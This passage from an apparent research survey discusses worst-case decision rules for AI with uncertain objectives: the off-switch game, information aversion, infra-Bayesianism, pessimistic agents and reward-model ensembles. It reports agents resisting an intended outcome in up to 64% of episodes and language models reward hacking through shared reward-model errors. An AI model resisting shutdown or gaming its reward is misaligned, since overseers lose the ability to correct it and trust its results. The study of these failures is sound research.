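This seems the best repair where engineers can manage it. It makes the zero point true instead of assumed, and it works for a Bayesian machine as well as a maxmin one. For the plant controller, a backup cooling system would remove the danger that made model B alarming. The machine's models also have to account for the backup, because the machine acts on them.

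Zhang and colleagues found some support for this approach. In one set of scenarios, agents resisted and cited their task in about 12% of all episodes. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, that share fell to about 6%. But the overall rate of resistance ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the intended outcome about as often whichever of the eight pressures the researchers reduced, including the risk that the work would fail without it.

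## Whether a worst-case agent wants to ask, and how it can learn

Outside the off-switch game, a machine may be free to ignore the answer to its question. If asking does not itself reduce utility, a machine that maximises expected utility never has a reason to avoid asking, but a machine that plans for the worst case sometimes does.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. If $e$ stands for the possible answers and $a$ for the possible actions, the theorem is

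$$\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a E_p[u(a)\mid e] \;\ge\; \max_a E_p[u(a)]$$

The right side is what the best action is worth now. The left side is the value the machine expects if it waits for the answer and then picks the best action. The machine could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, which would give the right side, so the left side is at least as large.

Suppose an action is worth 10 to a woman if she likes it and −6 if she doesn't, and the two are equally likely. Acting is worth 2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. The machine can first ask whether she likes the action, and her answer is right with probability $r$.

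| How often her answer is right ($r$) | What the machine does after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Follows her answer | 5 |
| 90% | Follows her answer | 4.2 |
| 65% | Follows her answer | 2.2 |
| 50% | Acts whatever she answers | 2 |
| 10% | Does the opposite | 4.2 |

If the machine has the correct error rate for the answers it gets, a worthless answer does no harm, and an answer that is usually wrong is as useful as one that is usually right.

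### Dilation

Now suppose the machine has no idea how reliable she is. Its set of distributions includes every value of $r$ from 0 to 1, and it uses the maxmin rule. Before it asks, every distribution in the set gives a 50% chance that she likes the action, so acting is still worth 2.

After a "yes", Bayes's rule changes that chance to $r$, and after a "no" to $1-r$. In both cases the chance now ranges from 0 to 1. The worst case for acting is then −6, so the machine stops and gets 0. Since it can foresee this, it prefers not to ask, and would give up almost 2 to avoid hearing her answer.

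Statisticians call it *dilation* when new information widens the range of probabilities. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) argues that someone who represents uncertainty with a set of distributions is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. In this example, ignoring her answer is worth 2 and using it is worth 0.

The problem remains even if the machine knows that she is right at least half the time. It then acts after a "yes" and stops after a "no", because a "no" might mean that she certainly dislikes the action. In the worst case, when she is right exactly half the time, this policy is worth only 1, so the machine still prefers not to ask. It asks only if it is sure that she is right more than 62.5% of the time.

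Decision theorists have known about this behaviour for decades. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that people who violate the independence axiom will sometimes turn down free information. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld found in 2008 that a rational agent with a set of probabilities might pay not to know something. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein treated such behaviour in 2009 as a reason to doubt that ambiguity aversion is rational.

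### Plans that don't survive the answer

The machine's trouble comes from changing its mind. Before it asks, it can compare four plans:

| Plan | Value if she is right with probability $r$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Act after either answer | 2 | 2 |
| Act only after a "yes" | $8r-3$ | −3 |
| Act only after a "no" | $5-8r$ | −3 |
| Stop after either answer | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to act after either answer. This is a hedge, because if acting after a "yes" is a mistake, acting after a "no" would have been right, and the loss and gain cancel out. Once she has answered "yes", however, the machine no longer counts what it would have gained after a "no", so it decides to stop. This is *dynamic inconsistency*, meaning that the machine will not choose to carry out the plan it chose in advance.

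A machine that could commit to its plan would have no reason to avoid the question, but no reason to ask it either, because its best plan is to ignore the answer.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described another remedy in 2003. They call a set of distributions *rectangular* if combining the probabilities of the answers from one member, the beliefs after a "yes" from a second and the beliefs after a "no" from a third always gives a distribution that is also in the set. If the set is rectangular, a maxmin agent that updates each distribution by Bayes's rule will stick to its plans.

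The set in the example is not rectangular, because it ties the two beliefs together. If the chance that she likes the action is $r$ after a "yes", it must be $1-r$ after a "no". To make the set rectangular, the designers have to let the two beliefs vary independently, which adds a distribution under which she dislikes the action whatever she answers. The worst case for acting without asking then falls from 2 to −6, and the machine stops. The machine is now consistent, but only because it no longer uses its one piece of information, that the odds were even. The set also has to be rectangular for the questions the machine expects to have answered, so expecting even a useless answer can lower the value of an action.

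Another approach is to choose a less demanding rule. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence to ones that require it. For example, a rule could allow any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. After a "yes", both acting and stopping would be allowed, so the machine could keep to its plan. This may be enough for a theory of rationality, but a designer still has to choose which of the two to program.

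### Caution about risk

A machine with precise probabilities can avoid information too. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, an option's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, unlikely improvements add little.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the woman likes the action. Acting is then worth $-6 + 0.8^2 \times 16 = 4.24$. If her answers are right 75% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance that she likes it to 57%. A machine that maximised expected utility would still act, but the risk-weighted value of acting is now about −0.8, so this one stops. Asking therefore leads to 10 with a probability of 60%, 0 with 35% and −6 with 5%, which is worth

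$$-6 + 0.95^2 \times 6 + 0.6^2 \times 10 \approx 3.0$$

The machine does better by not asking. In 20% of cases she would like the action but would answer "no", and a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes also gives extra weight to this kind of misleading evidence.

Neth uses both kinds of information aversion against the off-switch argument, which treats deferring as a way to learn. An obvious reply is that designers shouldn't build machines sensitive to ambiguity or risk. Neth answers that many people are sensitive to both and might want a machine that reflects this.

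Neth adds that even for a machine that maximises expected utility, Good's theorem holds only if the machine is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines will approximate it and may know that they do. Suppose the odds are even again and the woman is right 65% of the time. Asking is worth 2.2 if the machine interprets her answer correctly and −0.2 if it draws the opposite conclusion. If it expects to make that mistake more than about 8% of the time, it should act without asking.

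### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for learners whose hypotheses can't describe the world exactly. It keeps the worst-case rule but changes what counts as a hypothesis and how the learner updates. In an interview with AXRP, Kosoy argued that ordinary Bayesians have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they can only work with hypotheses simple enough for them to compute.

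An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, so it contains every mixture of its members. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits. The hypothesis that all the even-numbered bits are zero contains every distribution with this property. It leaves the odd-numbered bits open, so it can be true even if no computer could predict them. The learner has a prior over such sets. It finds a plan's worst case within each set and then averages the results.

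For Maria's shopping assistant, one such hypothesis would be that she buys the more expensive tomatoes on 50% to 70% of her trips. This hypothesis is true, although both of the assistant's original ones are false.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, and a very good predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he bets. But Omega can pick a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, so he wins only if he would be right about both, which has a one-in-four chance. He loses about 48 cents per bet on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses, sees that every bet loses money in the worst case, and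 declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by suspecting that Omega's choice depends on the truth and on the answers he will give, but Gelb finds it odd that he would need this causal picture.

The new update rule removes the inconsistency described above. Each distribution $\mu$ in the set has a weight $\lambda$ and a constant $b$. When the learner observes something, the raw update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

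Here $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, $g$ is the total payoff under the learner's plan, and $\mu(\cdot)$ is an expected value. This rule moves the value of the histories that didn't happen into the constant, where Bayes's rule would discard it. A final rescaling leaves the order of the options unchanged. If the set contains a single distribution, this rule gives the same result as Bayes's rule.

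Suppose the machine in the earlier example planned to act after either answer, and the woman answers "yes".

| Option after a "yes" | Value in this branch | Constant from the "no" branch | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | $8r-3$ | $5-8r$ | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | $5-8r$ | −3 |

The constant restores the hedge, so the machine acts as it planned to. Kosoy pointed out that, as a result, the right update depends on the learner's utility function and on what it would have done if something else had happened. This is unusual because beliefs in Bayesian theory depend on neither.

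### What the learner can guarantee

Worst-case planning would be of little use if the learner never improved. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved that it can improve in problems where it repeatedly chooses an option and sees what happens. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is unpredictable and may even depend on the lights. No fixed distribution describes the split, but the learner can still use the true hypothesis that the expected total is constant.

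If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis and $h^*(x)$ is the set of distributions it allows after option $x$, the best reward per round that anyone could guarantee is

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_P[r(x,y)]$$

where $y$ is the outcome. Kosoy measures regret as the difference between $T V^*$ and the learner's expected total reward after $T$ rounds. For a broad class of problems, it grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and with 100 times as many rounds the bound on it falls to about a tenth.

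This is a modest standard, because it compares the learner with a guaranteed minimum rather than with the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, accept it because in some of these problems, regret measured in hindsight has to grow exponentially with the time horizon. They extended the theory to tasks with several steps and found that the learner does not have to be overly pessimistic. If several of its hypotheses are true, its average reward will approach or exceed the highest minimum that any of them guarantees.

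Appel and Kosoy's method takes too long to run on large problems. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for a special case where rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about average outcomes. A simple version starts by assuming a narrow range of possible outcomes. It picks the option with the best worst case in that range, repeats it many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the range, the method widens the range to include it. It doesn't have to learn about outcomes that never turn up. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them almost certainly doesn't exist.

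All these guarantees still require one of the learner's hypotheses to be true, but a true hypothesis can now be incomplete. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns how a car can move without assuming anything about its driver. If the car did something that every hypothesis ruled out, the paper's bounds on the number of mistakes would no longer apply. Designers could ensure that at least one hypothesis is true by adding one that allows every outcome, but the guaranteed minimum under that hypothesis would be the worst possible outcome.

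### The 2026 experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind, for small problems with no memory from one round to the next. They first confirmed that an agent with a single distribution behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in all four test environments.

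In another test, one option paid off with a probability between 30% and 70% and the other with a probability between 40% and 80%, and both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of paying off. It beat Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as the infra-Bayesian, so this comparison shows little.

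The most informative test included a trap. One option gave a reward of 1 with 70% probability and the other with 30% probability, and the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the option with the higher chance of reward also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated safe and risky worlds as possible without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents had a prior, which was sometimes badly wrong.

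| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Its regret was close to the maximum when most worlds were safe. The figures imply 100 rounds, with each wrong choice adding 0.4 to regret, so the agent typically worked out which option had the higher reward and then avoided it for the other 99 rounds.

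Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how common traps are. Always choosing the higher-reward option loses about 960 in a risky world, and always avoiding it loses 40 in a safe one. So avoiding it is better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. A designer who can't tell whether 1% or 99% of worlds are risky has good reason to use the infra-Bayesian agent.

However, the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. Even the misled Bayesian gave the truth a probability of 1%, and the infra-Bayesian agent's list included both kinds of world. The regret of Aryal and colleagues' agents also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, unlike the regret in Kosoy's theorems.

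### Unknown objectives

Infra-Bayesianism was designed for unknown environments, and only part of it applies to unknown objectives. The update rule does, because a designer can treat the person's objective as a hidden fact about the world. In the example above, that fact was whether the woman liked the action, and the rule worked without difficulty.

The regret bounds are harder to transfer. They assume that the learner can calculate its reward from what it observes, as a city can calculate how long drivers waited at red lights. Rob never observes what a hotel booking was worth to Alice. He could ask her for a rating and treat that as the reward, but the guarantee would then apply to her ratings rather than to what the bookings were worth to her. If she rates the room and forgets about the journey to her meeting, Rob will learn to book excellent rooms even when they are far from her meetings.

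A set of objectives also has a problem that a set of environments does not. Suppose the set includes Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror images, in which the person wants the opposite and always chooses badly. An action that is worth 10 more than shutdown under one objective is then worth 10 less under its reverse. No action has a better worst case than shutdown, and the agent can't change this by observing the person longer, so the designers have to exclude the mirror images.

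Partial hypotheses may still help with missing features. Suppose Rob is sure that the hotel's comfort and price are together worth 45 to Alice, but thinks everything else about it could be worth anything from −75 to 75. The worst case for booking is −30, which happens to be the booking's true value, so he doesn't book. But he would be just as reluctant to book a hotel with the same comfort and price next door to her meeting. With a range of −40 to 40, he would book both. So the designers have to decide how much the features they haven't thought of could matter.

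### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduces an agent that plans for the worst case but consults a human mentor. It starts with a prior over models of the world and updates it by Bayes's rule. At each step it keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until together they cover a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those models.

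Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a separate rule for asking. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. The worst-case rule doesn't decide when the agent asks, so the design avoids the information aversion described above.

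Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Here $\mu_E$ is a model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior probability. Until $E$ happens, no observation can lower the probability of $\mu_E$ relative to that of the true model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers, and under that model causing $E$ is the worst thing it could do.

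Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or tell it that $E$ is bad. $E$ only has to be something a program could detect from the agent's records. If no earlier action had disabled the off switch, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to disable it. If Alice's mentor had never booked a hotel far from a meeting, the agent would probably avoid doing so, even if its reward did not depend on distance. This protects against a missing feature better than any decision rule discussed so far.

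The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If $\mu_E$ has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a $\beta$ of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take all the actions for a long initial period, which would raise the probability of the true model and of variants like $\mu_E$. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that has a precedent, such as booking a distant hotel if the mentor once did so by mistake.

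The proofs assume that the agent's lists contain both the true model of the world and the mentor's actual way of choosing. If the true model is missing, Bayes's rule will usually concentrate the agent's belief on the closest wrong one, and the agent stops being pessimistic because it has no alternatives left to consider. With $\beta$ at 95%, Maria's assistant would have only the taste hypothesis left on its list after ten typical trips, so its worst case would be the same as its best guess.

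Cohen and Hutter avoid this by letting the agent consider every model a computer program could express, which makes the assumption easy to accept. No real machine could calculate the resulting beliefs, and they say their agent is practical only with a very simple class of models. A class that simple is unlikely to contain the true model.

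## What experiments show about worst-case planning over learned objectives

Cohen and Hutter's pessimist is purely theoretical, but researchers have built simpler machines that plan for the worst case over several candidate objectives. Their experiments measure how well a machine performs when its designers have given it a wrong or incomplete objective. They don't test whether it would let itself be switched off, because none of these machines had an off switch or a human who could press one. They do show that how much protection a worst-case rule gives depends heavily on whether the true objective is among the machine's candidates.

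### A robot that meets lava

A designer usually writes a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the function as evidence about what she wants, and take into account which situations she wrote it for. The paper's test world, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and she tests her function on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot later has to cross a map where 5% of the squares are lava, which she never thought of.

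The robot values a route at $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ counts the squares of each terrain on the route and $w$ gives each terrain a weight. It assumes that a designer whose true weights are $w$ writes down a given reward function with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,k\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average $\phi$ of the routes that the function produces on the training map, and $k$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions. The formula means that she probably wrote a function that works well where she tested it. The training map has no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and her function gives no direct information about the true weight on lava. So the robot stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start, even if her function gave lava a weight of zero.

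This uncertainty makes no difference to a robot that maximises expected value, because it averages the candidates into a single list of weights. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The direct route has 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 10 steps on dirt. The robot's candidate values for crossing lava range from −20 to 20 and average 0. On average the direct route is worth −4 and the detour −10, so the robot drives through the lava. In the worst case the direct route is worth −24, so a maxmin robot takes the detour. If the range for lava were only −5 to 5, the worst case would be −9, and the maxmin robot would drive through the lava too.

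In the experiments, the cautious robot drew a sample of weights from its posterior and chose the route with the best worst case over that sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the share of runs in which it entered lava with the share for a robot that took the designer's function literally. When lava had its own feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided it. In another test, two terrain sensors always agreed on the training map, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious one went to a square that both sensors read as a target.

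A harder version had no lava feature. The robots saw each square as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted her reward directly to these numbers, the pattern was similar to before. When she instead trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target and rewarded the labels, both robots entered lava more often, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

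In these tests, the robot could represent the true reward, either because lava had its own weight or because a weighted sum of the 50 numbers could penalise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't expect the method to work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example of a likely failure is a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, because probably no weighted sum of those would match what the designer wants. So worst-case planning can make up for a feature that the designer forgot, as long as the robot can still represent it.

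Like every maxmin planner, the robot also needed a zero point. If its starting position is worth zero under every candidate, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by setting the value of the average training route to zero, which made the robot try to behave as it would have on the training map. They expect the best choice of zero point to vary with the situation.

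The cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the key improvement would be to let the robot ask the designer follow-up questions, but did not test this.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models usually learn the objective from people's ratings. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score $r$. Under the noisily rational formula from the off-switch game, the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters will prefer. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, or let it write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score (*best-of-n*). Either method may produce answers that score well but that people would dislike, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

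One defence is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that developers train separately on the same ratings and treat as a set of candidate objectives. Suppose five reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad, but fools one model | 8, 0, 0, 0, −1 | 1.4 | −2.3 | −1 |
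| Bad, but fools all five | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The mean ranks the answer overrated by one model above the good answer. The two cautious rules correct this, but the answer overrated by every model still ranks first under all three rules.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that these ways of combining scores are closely related. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training just described. When the scores are equally likely, the multiplier rule gives roughly the mean if $\lambda$ is very large and the lowest score if $\lambda$ is close to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the rule subtracts the variance divided by $2\lambda$ from the mean.

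That last formula is a popular shortcut, but it can be far too pessimistic when the scores are not normally distributed. For the answer that one model overrates, the multiplier rule with $\lambda = 1$ gives about −0.1, while the shortcut gives −5.5, even though no model scored the answer below −1. Variance estimates are also poor in small ensembles, with a typical error of about 71% for five models, according to Hahami and colleagues.

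Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on real ratings. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which controls the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

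Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make scores from different reward models comparable. Ratings of pairs only determine the difference between two scores, so each model's scores for a prompt could all be shifted by a different constant. The lowest score across several models would then be meaningless. To prevent this, they added a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

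On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones agreed with raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Combining such models helped:

| What picked the best summary | How often it beat the original model's summary |
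|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with separate pretraining | 90% |

The choice of rule mattered little. Taking the mean score usually worked best or nearly best, and taking the lowest score was generally worse, although the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were smaller.

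The judge in this comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same ratings as the reward models being compared, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the largest models with a different judge, a language model that had not seen those ratings. The second judge also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but its verdicts showed more reward hacking when the developers trained the evaluated language model on the scores.

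### Errors that every model shares

Ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes that training produced even with an ensemble of separately pretrained models:

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the rating data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied much more from the post.
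- Summaries that the developers trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- The accuracy-trained summaries also left out more numbers.

Training against each member separately led to similar changes, although only three of the five members pushed the rate of lists as high as the ensemble did. The truth lay outside the set here, because the models tended to overvalue the same things. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the examples they learned from but badly far from them, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Training pushes the language model into those distant regions.

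No way of combining the scores can correct an error that is exactly the same in every model. If all five overrate an answer by 2, the mean, the lowest score and the multiplier value all rise by 2. The disagreement between the models doesn't change, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't help either.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging more reward models doesn't help with this kind of error. In their setup, training maximises the score $r$ minus a penalty $\tau$ for each unit of divergence from the original language model. The optimal language model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales. If developers average the scores of $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same training process, the trained language model's performance on the true objective approaches that of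 one trained on $\bar r$, the average over all the reward models that the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The ensemble approaches the ideal result if $\bar r$ is the true objective, but if the reward models share a bias, it approaches the policy for the biased average. Using four times as many models halves the bound on the random part of the error but does not change the bias.

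A moderate bias can have a large effect. Suppose a language model originally writes lists in 8% of its answers, and the average reward model overrates lists by $2.4\tau$, although they are no better or worse than other answers. Training multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, which raises the share to 49%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, but their theorem may explain what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

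Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ gives an answer of quality $q$ the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. With $J$ judges, the variance of the average error is $\text{Var}(c) + \text{Var}(u)/J$, while the expected disagreement is proportional to $\text{Var}(u)$ alone. If $c$ and $u$ both have a variance of 1, a single judge has an error variance of 2 and four judges have 1.25. The four are therefore worth only 1.6 independent judges, and no number of judges would be worth more than two. In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5.

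They also proved that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and every judge overrates it by 5. A developer needs outside evidence of quality to tell which is true.

Mathematics problems provide such evidence because a program can check the final answer. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, then used scores from five judges to pick one answer per problem. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave correct answers to 12 problems, picking the one with the highest minimum score gave 13, and using the best single judge gave 9. None of the six rules they tried was reliably better or worse than the mean. The model wrote at least one correct answer for only 41% of the problems, so the test could have missed modest differences. Still, the results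 are consistent with the earlier finding that the choice of rule matters little.

Shared errors would also make a machine less likely to defer to humans. If all its reward models scored a harmful plan above shutdown, it would have no incentive to ask before acting.

### Training against every correlated objective

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used an infinite set of objectives instead of just five reward models. They start with a proxy objective and a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving that is safe but not very good. Their set contains every objective that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy encounters. In other situations, the proxy and the true objective may differ by any amount.

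This set can include objectives that depend on features the proxy ignores. In a pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy counted infections and the severity of restrictions, while the true objective also included political costs. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true objective concerned commuting time.

The worst case over all these objectives has an exact formula. Suppose the new policy's average proxy score is $A$ standard deviations above the reference policy's. Let $\chi^2$ measure how far its behaviour has moved away from the reference policy, by adding up the squared change in how often each action occurs in each situation, divided by how often it occurred before. If the true objective is in the set, and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then its true improvement is at least

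$$\rho A - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - A^2}$$

The machine chooses the policy for which this guarantee is highest. For a policy that raises the proxy score by one standard deviation, the guarantee looks like this:

| Correlation with the truth | $\chi^2 = 1$ | $\chi^2 = 2$ | $\chi^2 = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.52 | −1.43 |

The machine has to stay close to the reference policy unless its proxy is good enough to guarantee that larger changes in behaviour won't make things worse.

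Liu and colleagues tested this max-min method in five environments, including the training of a language model. In the language-model environment, a 70-million-parameter model gave the proxy score, and an 8-billion-parameter model gave the score treated as true. They compared the method with an ensemble and with an earlier method called ORPO, which optimises the proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. The ensemble improved the true score only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case result was lower than the max-min method's. Across the environments they report in detail, max-min training had better worst-case results than ORPO and was competitive on the true objective.

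The worst-case comparison favours the max-min method because it uses the same kind of set that the method trained against. The results exclude runs in which a policy did something that the reference policy never did, because the worst case in those runs has no limit.

A variant of the method shows more clearly how the choice of set affects results. It considers only objectives that are weighted sums of known features, which makes the set smaller and more realistic. When Liu and colleagues evaluated it with the proxy's features, it had the best worst-case results. When they used the true objective's features instead, some of which were absent from training, its performance fell, while the general version's hardly changed. Both versions used the same max-min rule, but the smaller set left out features that mattered to the true objective.

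The designers still have to choose $\rho$, the assumed correlation. Too high a value can exclude the true objective, while with too low a value the guarantee for a policy that raises the proxy score still holds but is weaker. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best value. They tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a system that controls patients' blood sugar.

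### A failure with the truth in the set

Worst-case planning can fail even if the set of candidate objectives contains the true one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a machine that must pick an acceptable answer from a pool. The machine learns which answers people accepted on earlier questions. On a new question, it rules out every objective that conflicts with this evidence or implies that the whole pool is unacceptable. A pessimistic machine then picks an answer only if that answer is acceptable under all the remaining objectives.

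This works well in one of their examples. Suppose a chatbot can write answers of nine different lengths, and people accept every answer up to a length limit that differs for each question. If any answer in the pool is acceptable, the shortest one is. The pessimistic machine picks the shortest and is always right. A machine that first learns a fixed rule for which answers are acceptable, and then applies it to new questions, can do no better than guess.

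Now suppose every question has one short answer and one long one. People always accept the short answer and sometimes accept the long one, except on a single question, where the pattern is reversed. The machine can't identify the exception in advance. When it gets a new question with both answers in the pool, only the short answer is acceptable under one remaining objective, and only the long answer is acceptable under another. In the worst case for each answer, people reject it, so the pessimistic machine rejects both.

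But a machine that always gave the short answer would be wrong on at most one question. Hanneke and colleagues proved that a different method succeeds in both examples. It learns to compare answers in pairs, then runs a tournament among the candidates and picks the one with the most wins.

This result applies to the most extreme form of pessimism, which gives a far-fetched objective as much influence as a likely one. If there were 1,000 questions and each was equally likely to be the exception, the short answer would have at least a 99.9% chance of being acceptable. A maxmin machine that considered only distributions close to those odds would choose the short answer.

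### The same preferences in different sets

In these studies, changing the set of candidate objectives usually mattered more than changing the decision rule. Pretraining ensemble members separately helped more than switching between cautious rules, and whether pessimism worked depended on which objectives were possible. Even representing the same preferences differently in the set can change the result.

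Two of the three researchers who wrote the work on correlated objectives also worked on *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the fact that many reward functions express the same preferences. For example, designers can add a bonus for entering a state and take it back when the machine leaves. This changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. A set that contains every reward function within some distance of a starting point therefore includes many duplicates.

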